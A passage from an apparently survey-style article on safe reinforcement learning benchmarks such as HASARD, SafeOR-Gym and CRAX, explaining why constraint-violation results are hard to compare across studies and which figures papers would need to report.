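| Cross lava | Health lost in the lava | 25.8 (49) | 35.3 (50) |
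| Collect medicine | Picking up harmful items | 13.5 (5.1) | 36.9 (4.2) |
| Shoot moving targets | Killing bystanders | 14.5 (5.0) | 16.4 (5.0) |
| Climb down a cave | Injuries from falls | 54.0 (50) | 104.6 (22) |
| Blow up barrels | Killing bystanders or injuring oneself | 20.5 (4.9) | 37.1 (4.1) |

The human's advantage came more from strategy than from precision. In the medicine task, for example, the lights go out periodically, and the human looked for night-vision goggles first, which none of the algorithms learned to do consistently. The human results are averages over ten episodes, and the human had more controls than the agents, so the results show what is possible but not how well people in general would do.

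HASARD also has a mode with a budget of zero, which comes closest to a state-wise constraint. A single violation ends the episode or erases most of the agent's progress. PPO-Lagrangian earned almost no reward in five of the six tasks because it learned to do as little as possible. In the sixth, it climbed down the cave with hardly any falls. Tomilin and colleagues suggest lowering the budget gradually during training, but they haven't tested this.

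### Power stations, warehouses and factories

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi et al., 2025) applies the same algorithms to industrial planning problems. Its nine environments include switching power stations on and off, ordering stock, scheduling maintenance and blending raw materials. The reward is profit or negative operating cost, and the safety cost covers broken rules, such as restarting a generator before its minimum rest period ends.

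Some of these environments contain a kind of safety filter that corrects impossible actions. For example, if an agent in the chemical plant tries to process a batch of 50 units with only enough material for 30, the simulator processes 30 and adds the difference of 20, multiplied by a penalty weight, to the cost. The cost also includes a count of stocks outside their limits. Because it combines these two quantities, the usual budget of 25 is hard to interpret here, and a high cost may reflect attempted actions that the simulator corrected.

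Conventional optimisation software can find the best possible plan for these problems, so an algorithm's reward can be compared with it. Ramanujam and colleagues consider a problem solved if an algorithm's reward is within 35 percent of the optimum and its cost is below 25. At least one algorithm achieved this in five of eight case studies, including one with five power stations over 24 hours. None did so in the blending problem or the two chemical production problems, where a slight change in an action can make a plan impossible. TRPO-Lagrangian performed best overall. In seven of the eight cases, no other algorithm had both a higher reward and a lower cost.

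### Fast simulation with three levels of difficulty

Training on Safety-Gymnasium is slow because the physics runs on ordinary processors. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) runs thousands of copies of a task at once on a graphics processor. In three tasks shared by both suites, CRAX reached 25 to 180 times the maximum speed of Safety-Gymnasium. The full set of experiments took two weeks on one processor, compared with an estimated nearly a year.

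CRAX has eight tasks, each with three levels. The table gives the highest reward among policies with an average cost below 25, after 500 million training steps.

| Task | What adds to the cost | Level 1 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals | Entering or touching hazards | 34.3 (PPO-Lagrangian) | 56.0 (P3O) |
| Push a block | Entering or touching hazards | 64.3 (FOCOPS) | 40.8 (FOCOPS) |
| Circle a point | Leaving the arena; hazards on level 3 | 114.5 (CRPO) | 57.7 (FOCOPS) |
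| Run | Exceeding a speed limit | 2,443 (PPO-Lagrangian) | 903 (PPOPID) |
| Walk under a low ceiling | Rising too high | 5,230 (PPO) | 2,753 (P3O) |
| Walk on some of six legs | Putting down a forbidden foot | 16.6 (P3O) | 0.1 (P3O) |
| Follow a path | Stepping into hazards or falling | 9,137 (P3O) | 4,303 (PPO with costs subtracted) |
| Reach with an arm | Moving the arm over hazards | 176.6 (PPOSauté) | 125.4 (FOCOPS) |

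No algorithm is best on every task. P3O, which raises a penalty whenever the policy exceeds the limit, and FOCOPS, which restricts the size of policy updates, perform best most often. On the hardest walking task, where the robot may use only its two middle legs, every policy that stayed within the limit hardly moved. On level 1 of the low-ceiling task, the limit makes no difference because even unconstrained PPO stays below it.

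The limit of 25 also applies to episodes of different lengths. It allows an average cost of 0.125 per step in the 200-step arm task, but only 0.0125 in the 2,000-step running task.

Tomilin and colleagues also measure violations during training by the average amount by which episode cost exceeds the limit, as a fraction of the limit. With a limit of 25, an episode cost of 37.5 throughout training gives a result of 0.5. A cost of 24 throughout gives 0, even though the agent may enter a hazard in every episode. Among the four algorithms measured on level 1, P3O generally exceeded the limit most. In the running task, its average excess was larger than the limit itself, though its finished policy met the limit.

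Safety-Gymnasium remains useful alongside CRAX. CRAX's navigation tasks are deliberately harder, so their scores are not comparable with Safety-Gymnasium's. The ant's speed-limit task, when matched across the two suites, gave similar results in both, with a reward near 3,000 and a cost that fluctuated around 25.

### Which suites involve a person?

| Suite | Usual constraint | Violations during training | Live human |
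|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | Total per episode | Average cost per step | No |
| Safety-Gymnasium | Total per episode | Chart of episode costs | No |
| GUARD | Set by the algorithm; includes state-wise methods | Average cost per step | No |
| MetaDrive | Set by the study | Number of violations in many takeover studies | Yes, with takeover |
| HASARD | Total per episode, with an optional zero-tolerance mode | Training curves | As a player only |
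| SafeOR-Gym | Total per episode | Training curves | No |
| CRAX | Total per episode | Average excess over the limit | No |

SafeRL-Kit is not in the table because it borrows its tasks from other simulators. Of the suites listed, only MetaDrive was designed to let a person correct an agent as it learns. None of the suites supplies a standard set of human labels or comparisons. HASARD includes a human player's score for comparison, but the agents don't learn from that player. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that Safety-Gymnasium does not fully cover the safety constraints that matter when people and AI systems work together.

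### Stand-ins for the human

The cheapest substitute for human evaluators is a script that reads the true cost. Safety-Gymnasium returns a cost at every step, so a script can label millions of steps or compare thousands of episodes at almost no expense. Chirra and colleagues trained RLSF this way, as Li and colleagues did PbCRL. This method can show whether an algorithm can recover a constraint from good answers, but not whether people would give such answers or how many they would give before tiring.

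Researchers sometimes make some of the scripted answers wrong at random. This is an easier test than real human error because people may repeatedly miss the same danger, which harms a method like RLSF more than scattered mistakes do.

For takeovers, a simulated supervisor must be able to drive as well as recognise danger, so many studies use a trained expert policy, as Cai and colleagues did for AIM. Such an expert can supervise thousands of steps and lets researchers repeat the experiment exactly, but unlike a human, it reacts instantly and has no lapses in attention. Researchers can add an artificial delay, as Zhu and colleagues did. Training the expert usually requires the reward or cost function that human feedback is supposed to replace.

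A third kind of stand-in uses a formula for when a person would intervene, as in the simulations for RLIF, RIFT and MILE. The test is too easy if the learner assumes the same formula. Researchers can check such a stand-in, as Teegavarapu and colleagues did, by comparing the ranking of algorithms it produces with the ranking real supervisors produce.

Studies with real people include the reaction times, misunderstandings and changes of mind that simulated feedback leaves out. Most use only one to ten supervisors per experiment, who are sometimes the researchers themselves, as in the Atari experiments. Studies with real robots add sensor noise and physical contact, but operators stop the robots before serious damage, so these studies contain few examples of the accidents that matter most.

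Recordings of people, such as Wang's collection of corrections, let researchers test a new model of human behaviour without recruiting anyone. They are less useful for training an agent, because the people recorded can't respond to what the new agent does.

### What the simulations leave out

Hazards in SafetyPointGoal1 have no physical effect. The robot can cross one and keep collecting reward, whereas a real robot might get stuck or break. An algorithm can therefore gather thousands of examples of violations, which would be impossible if the first violation ended the experiment.

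Benchmarks also often make perception too easy. When Tomilin and colleagues replaced the usual sensor readings in CRAX with camera images, no algorithm learned a useful policy on five of the eight tasks, even without a constraint. HASARD requires agents to learn from images, but its graphics are coarse, its physics is simple and most of its controls are either on or off. Tomilin and colleagues expect agents trained in it to need substantial changes before they could act in the real world.

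In HASARD's tasks, an agent can also always avoid every cost, which isn't always possible in traffic. Most of SafeOR-Gym's test cases are deterministic, so demand follows the forecast and machines don't break down unexpectedly. When Ramanujam and colleagues added random machine failures to one case, most algorithms performed about as well as before.

Situations that involve people, such as shared control between a person and an AI system, are the hardest to simulate, and Ji and colleagues expect this difficulty to shift more training to real systems. They also caution that results from Safety-Gymnasium may not carry over to complex real applications, and they leave testing its policies on physical robots to future work.

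## Why are results hard to compare across studies?

A car trained with HG-DAgger in the MetaDrive simulator reached its destination in 4 percent of test drives in the study that introduced HACO and in 61 percent in the study that introduced AIM. HACO's success rate ranged from 83 percent in its original study to 11 percent in a later one. All these studies used MetaDrive, but they differed in the supervisors, the controls the supervisors used and the amount of training.

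### One word for several limits

Even a single results table can contain two definitions of safety. Chirra and colleagues gave RLSF a cost budget of zero on some tasks and of 35 or 40 on others. RLSF stayed within its budget in Point Goal with about 3.5 percent of steps unsafe (an average cost of 35 per episode), but exceeded its budget of zero in Point Circle with only 1.9 percent unsafe. For the zero-budget tasks, the researchers also treat all methods with violations on less than 1 percent of steps as equally safe, which allows almost ten violations in an episode of 1,000 steps.

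Researchers sometimes relax a strict limit because agents earn too little reward under it. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) raised the cost limit from 0 to 0.1 on several tasks for this reason. Others change the limit to match earlier work. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) trains policies with state-wise information. However, it follows the usual test for its benchmark and counts a policy as safe if its average cost per episode is at most 10 or 5, depending on the task. The paper acknowledges that this test does not measure state-wise safety.

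An average can also hide where violations happen. In *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026) give the example of a planner who faces two equally likely situations and tolerates violations in 5 percent of missions. A cautious plan earns a reward of 0.8. It never breaks a limit in the first situation but does so 10 percent of the time in the second, so its average is 5 percent. If the 5 percent tolerance applies to each situation separately, the planner has to stand down in the second, which earns 0.3, and the average reward falls to 0.55. In their tests in a war-game simulator, a method that constrained the average could stay within the overall tolerance and still break limits at almost four times the allowed rate in one scenario.

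### Violations in training and in testing

Many studies report violations only for the finished policy. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also measured them during training in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, the study behind SafeRL-Kit. The table shows the percentage of steps with a violation, averaged over five runs, in a task where a cart had to balance a pole without letting it turn too fast.

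| Method | Finished policy | Whole of training |
|---|---|---|
| Unrolling Safety Layer | 0.00 | 1.8 |
| FAC | 0.02 | 2.1 |
| Lagrangian | 0.03 | 9.1 |
| Recovery RL | 0.10 | 16.6 |
| Safety layer | 6.98 | 18.3 |
| No constraint | 12.89 | 20.0 |

The first four methods look almost equally safe after training. But over 100,000 training steps, Recovery RL had about 16,600 violations and FAC about 2,100.

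### When a crash ends the episode

In the driving simulator that Chirra and colleagues used, an episode ends when the car hits another vehicle. Until then, the car incurs costs for speeding, leaving the road, driving backwards or getting too close to other vehicles. Suppose one car speeds on every step and crashes after 10 steps, while another speeds on 30 of 100 steps and never crashes. The first car's total cost is about 10 and the second's is 30, so by this measure the car that crashed looks safer.

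Dividing by episode length ranks these two cars correctly, but it doesn't solve the problem. A third car might drive perfectly for about 50 steps, then crash after only one or two costly steps, giving it the lowest rate of the three, at 2 to 4 percent. In Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks, by contrast, the robot carries on after entering a hazard, so one episode can contain hundreds of violations. Readers can compare such figures only if the studies also report how long episodes lasted and how they ended.

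### Unequal knowledge and unequal tuning

Zhang and colleagues point out that methods with no violations during training usually rely on a known model of the dynamics or a carefully designed safety function. Comparing these methods with one that has neither measures the value of that knowledge as well as the quality of the algorithm.

Even the form of the cost can give a method information that affects its results. Dalal and colleagues' safety layer had no violations when it received distances that let it anticipate them. Zhang and colleagues instead gave it a cost that was 0 until a violation and 1 during it. On their Safety Gym task, it violated the constraint on 5.2 percent of steps, barely below the 5.4 percent for an unconstrained agent.

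The choice of baselines also affects how results compare. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a new safe method should be expected to have fewer violations than unconstrained PPO, and recommends comparing it with PPO-Lagrangian, CPO, a filter based on barrier functions, a rule-based controller and a cautious method trained on recorded data.

It also warns that if researchers tune one algorithm extensively and leave another on its default settings, the comparison partly measures tuning effort. Safe algorithms can be particularly sensitive to their settings. Zhang and colleagues found that a higher learning rate for the penalty weight λ could sharply reduce the performance of Lagrangian methods, especially FAC. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, some standard algorithms were hard to train on a safe-driving task with the default settings of a popular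 library, and limiting the size of policy updates made them more stable. A study that had kept the defaults would have compared its method against much weaker baselines. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) reduces this problem by automatically searching for good settings for each method on each benchmark.

### Three training protocols in HACO's table

Li and colleagues compared HACO with standard reinforcement learning and with two other methods that learn from takeovers, HG-DAgger and IWR. Both imitate the human, but IWR gives the takeover data more weight. The human time in the last column is an estimate from the pace of the study's other sessions.

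| | SAC, PPO and CPO variants | HACO | HG-DAgger and IWR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1,000,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 demonstrated, 20,000 supervised |
| Runs | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Uses the simulator's reward | yes | no | no |
| Human time per run | none | about 50 minutes | about 80 minutes |

Training the standard algorithms for a million steps gives them an advantage over HACO in test scores but a disadvantage in total training violations, because violations add up over training. A fairer comparison would count the violations each method committed before reaching the same success rate.

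The standard safe algorithms also had a cost limit of 1. SAC-Lagrangian's 0.72 violations per test drive were within that limit, so its training did not push the number lower. The comparison with HACO therefore doesn't show how safe SAC-Lagrangian would have been with a limit of zero.

HG-DAgger and IWR received more human data than HACO, which favours them. But they updated their policies only after the initial demonstrations and after each of four rounds of supervision. They were also run only once each. SAC-Lagrangian's success rate had a standard deviation of 0.29 between runs, so a single run is weak evidence for IWR's success rate of 0.64 or HG-DAgger's of 0.04.

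How steps are counted can even change which method looks safer in training. HG-DAgger's 38 violations work out to 0.8 per 1,000 steps if the demonstrations count and 1.9 if only the supervised driving does, compared with 1.0 for HACO. The table's training-data column also mixes units. For GAIL, an imitation method that practises in the simulator, it lists the 36,000 demonstrated steps, although the agent had about 3,700 violations during its own practice.

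One person took part in each experiment, so the results can't show how much HACO depends on its supervisor. In theory, it depends a great deal, because the upper bound that Li and colleagues derive on failures during training rises with how often the human acts unsafely and how often they fail to stop an unsafe action. The paper reports 0.16 violations per drive for the human driver, but not how often the driver failed to intervene.

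### Best runs and averages in RLSF's table

Chirra and colleagues ran every method six times. They report the best run for the methods given the true cost function, but the average for RLSF and its two direct competitors, because they treat the methods with the known cost as an upper bound for RLSF to match.

Comparing RLSF's average with PPO-Lagrangian's best run understates how well RLSF does on reward. In Point Circle, RLSF's average reward was 36.4, which is 80 percent of the 45.3 that PPO-Lagrangian earned in its best run. If results are roughly normally distributed, the best of six runs is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. RLSF's standard deviation was about 4.4, so its best run would probably have earned about 42, or 93 percent of PPO-Lagrangian's best.

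Comparing another method's best run with RLSF's average may make RLSF look safer, because a run with an unusually high reward may have taken more risks. In the Blocked Swimmer task, PPO-Lagrangian's best run violated the constraint on 3.9 percent of steps, compared with an average of 0.01 percent for RLSF. Without results from the other five PPO-Lagrangian runs, readers can't tell whether 3.9 percent was typical.

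Chirra and colleagues also gave the two competing methods feedback on every episode, roughly ten thousand in all, while RLSF received it on 650 to 7,900 episodes in the benchmark tasks. They describe this as an advantage for the competing methods, which it was when every method received one label per episode. In Point Goal, however, RLSF received a label for every step, while the competing methods received one label per episode, indicating whether its total cost was within the limit. RLSF therefore had several hundred times as many labels in that task, despite receiving feedback on fewer episodes.

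### Hours, steps, takeovers and labels

HACO and RLSF measure human effort in different units. HACO used about 50 minutes of human supervision, including 8,316 steps of driving, or about 14 minutes at ten steps per second. RLSF needed labels for 890 episodes in Point Circle. Without knowing how long a label takes, we can't tell which method requires more human effort.

An evaluator would need more than 12 hours to watch these 890 episodes of 500 steps each at ten steps per second, or about an hour and a quarter at 100 steps per second. The study has no timing data because a script supplied the labels.

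Time alone doesn't measure the human's effort, because some work is more tiring. Li and colleagues had their participants rest for at least three hours after each session of about an hour. The number of takeovers also matters, because sixty one-second takeovers are very different work from a single one-minute takeover, even though the human controls the same number of steps. ThriftyDAgger's measure of the human's burden takes the number of takeovers into account.

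### What zero violations can show

If a policy violates its constraint in a fraction p of episodes, the probability of seeing no violation in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. A policy that violates its constraint in 1 percent of episodes has about a 5 percent chance of completing a 300-episode test without a violation (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So 300 episodes without a violation establish with 95 percent confidence only that the violation rate is below about 1 percent.

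The next table gives this upper limit for other numbers of episodes. The examples show how many test episodes some studies used, not how many violations they found.

| Episodes, all without a violation | Rate could still be as high as | Study with a test of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Ramanujam and colleagues |
| 60 | 4.9% | *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* |
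| 128 | 2.3% | Tomilin and colleagues |
| 200 | 1.5% | Bagci and colleagues, per scenario |
| 300 | 1.0% | |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | |

Most of these tests were meant to estimate an average cost, which can take fewer episodes. The 60 episodes in the second row come from three separately trained policies, with 20 episodes each. If one of those policies had no violations in its 20 episodes, its true violation rate could still be as high as 14 percent.

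Comparing two safe policies takes even more data. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between violation rates of 1 percent and 0.5 percent, a study would need about 4,700 episodes for each policy. The episodes must also resemble the conditions in which the agent will work, because test drives in dry weather, however many, can't show how high the crash rate on ice might be.

Bagci and colleagues calculate an upper confidence limit on the violation rate for each scenario. A policy can have at most 4 violations in 200 tests to show with 95 percent confidence that its violation rate is below 5 percent. They also point out that if a learner always stands down, its perfect record doesn't show whether it failed to find a safe plan or none existed.

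### Luck in training

The random seed sets a network's initial weights and the random choices during training, so the same algorithm can produce a good policy with one seed and a bad one with another. According to *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach, 2026), Henderson and colleagues showed that unreported implementation details can reverse published conclusions, and Agarwal and colleagues argued that averages over a few runs do not reliably rank algorithms.

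Averages from only a few runs are imprecise. Under the usual formula, a 95 percent confidence interval extends 9 standard deviations on either side of the average with two runs, 2.5 with three, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten. When Tomilin and colleagues tested how many runs CRAX needed, the intervals narrowed quickly up to five runs and slowly after that, and the team chose ten. The original SCPO results came from two runs per task, which may be one reason SCPO's cost on the eight-pillar task was so much higher in the follow-up study.

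Safety costs can vary even more than rewards. In one task in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, the new method's total cost averaged 393 with a standard deviation of 452, across five seeds and several versions of the task. CPO averaged 496 with a standard deviation of 110. An operator who can train only one policy might reasonably prefer CPO, whose cost is higher on average but more consistent.

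### Errors that do not crash the simulator

Researchers can reduce the effect of luck by testing every method with the same seeds, so that they all face the same conditions. Moumni and colleagues found that this had failed in their simulator, in which agents assign electric cars to charging stations. The agents and the simulated stations shared a random number generator. Because some agents used more random numbers than others, the stations broke down at different times even with identical seeds. The total number of breakdowns differed in 34 of 42 matched pairs of runs.

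Another error inflated a count of rejections, which is similar to a count of violations. The program was supposed to record one rejection whenever a car failed to get a charging place, but it recorded another for every second the car kept waiting. In one set of runs it reported an average of 9,402 rejections per episode, although only 75 cars had set out. In one city the error multiplied the count by 8.9 to 12.5, depending on the agent, so two agents with the same true number of rejections could appear to differ by 40 percent.

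A third error shrank one part of the reward to a ten-thousandth of its intended size. None of these errors stopped the program or produced obviously impossible scores. Moumni and colleagues later repeated an earlier comparison with separate random generators and reached the same conclusion, so an error of this kind does not always invalidate a result. Their audit covers one project outside safe reinforcement learning and can't show how common such errors are. But violation counts in safety benchmarks come from similar code, and a cost per second is easy to confuse with a cost per event.

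In *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality*, Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) choose a policy first and then construct a task for which it is provably optimal. Researchers can then measure how far each algorithm is from the optimum, whereas an ordinary ranking can't show whether all the algorithms are poor. An agent that scored clearly above the optimum would also reveal a mistake in the simulator.

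### Can a script replace the evaluator?

Scripted evaluators remove several of these difficulties. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses simulated users because they are quick, repeatable and give each agent the same amount of information. *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) notes that studies with human users are expensive and hard to reproduce, because participants get tired and learn as they go. If the same person supervises two algorithms in turn, practice may improve the second algorithm's results or fatigue may worsen them.

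A script can also supervise enough runs to produce reliable averages, which people rarely can, so it is well suited to testing whether one part of an algorithm matters.

*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that results with simulated evaluators can differ from those with human users. The most direct test is the Q-OIL study described earlier, in which simulated supervisors produced the same ranking of algorithms as real people only if the simulated ones reacted to stalled progress. In that task, a script can stand in for people if it intervenes for the same reasons they do, but researchers had to record people to find that out. The study was about robot manipulation and did not focus on preventing accidents.

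Research on AI assistants shows other ways simulated people can mislead. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), 45 participants used assistants in a cooking simulator. Simulated users reproduced most of their behaviour but spoke to the assistants much more often, possibly because they were repeatedly prompted to decide whether to speak. A scripted supervisor that has to decide at every step whether to intervene could do so too often for the same reason. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that users simulated by language models were too cooperative and tended to work around an agent's errors instead of objecting. If simulated supervisors did the same in a safety study, the study would lose those objections, which are its most important data.

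It is not yet known whether people would label episodes for RLSF as accurately as the script did, and Chirra and colleagues call for experiments with human evaluators. If a few people each labelled the same hundred episodes, researchers could measure how often the labellers miss a danger and whether they miss the same ones. Researchers could then build those errors into the script and still use it, with its advantages, in the main experiment.

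### The figures a study would need to report

Researchers can make their results comparable without agreeing on one benchmark. If papers reported the following figures, readers could do most of the conversions themselves.

| What to report | What it allows readers to do |
|---|---|
| The cost function, its limit, and whether the limit applies to a step, an episode or an average | See which constraint the policy met |
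| Violations in training and in testing, each with the number of steps and episodes | Calculate rates and upper limits for rare events |
| Average episode length and what ends an episode | Compare tasks that stop at a crash with tasks that continue |
| Reward or success rate | Recognise an agent that is safe only because it does nothing |
| The result of every run | Estimate the role of luck and compare averages with averages |
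| Models, demonstrations and cost signals given to each method, and the number of settings tried | Judge whether the rivals had a fair chance |
| Number of people, minutes present, steps controlled, takeovers and labels | Compare the human effort |

Most of these figures are already in a study's logs. For example, Li and colleagues do not report the number of takeovers, but their algorithm recorded whether the human was in control at every step, so the takeovers can be counted.
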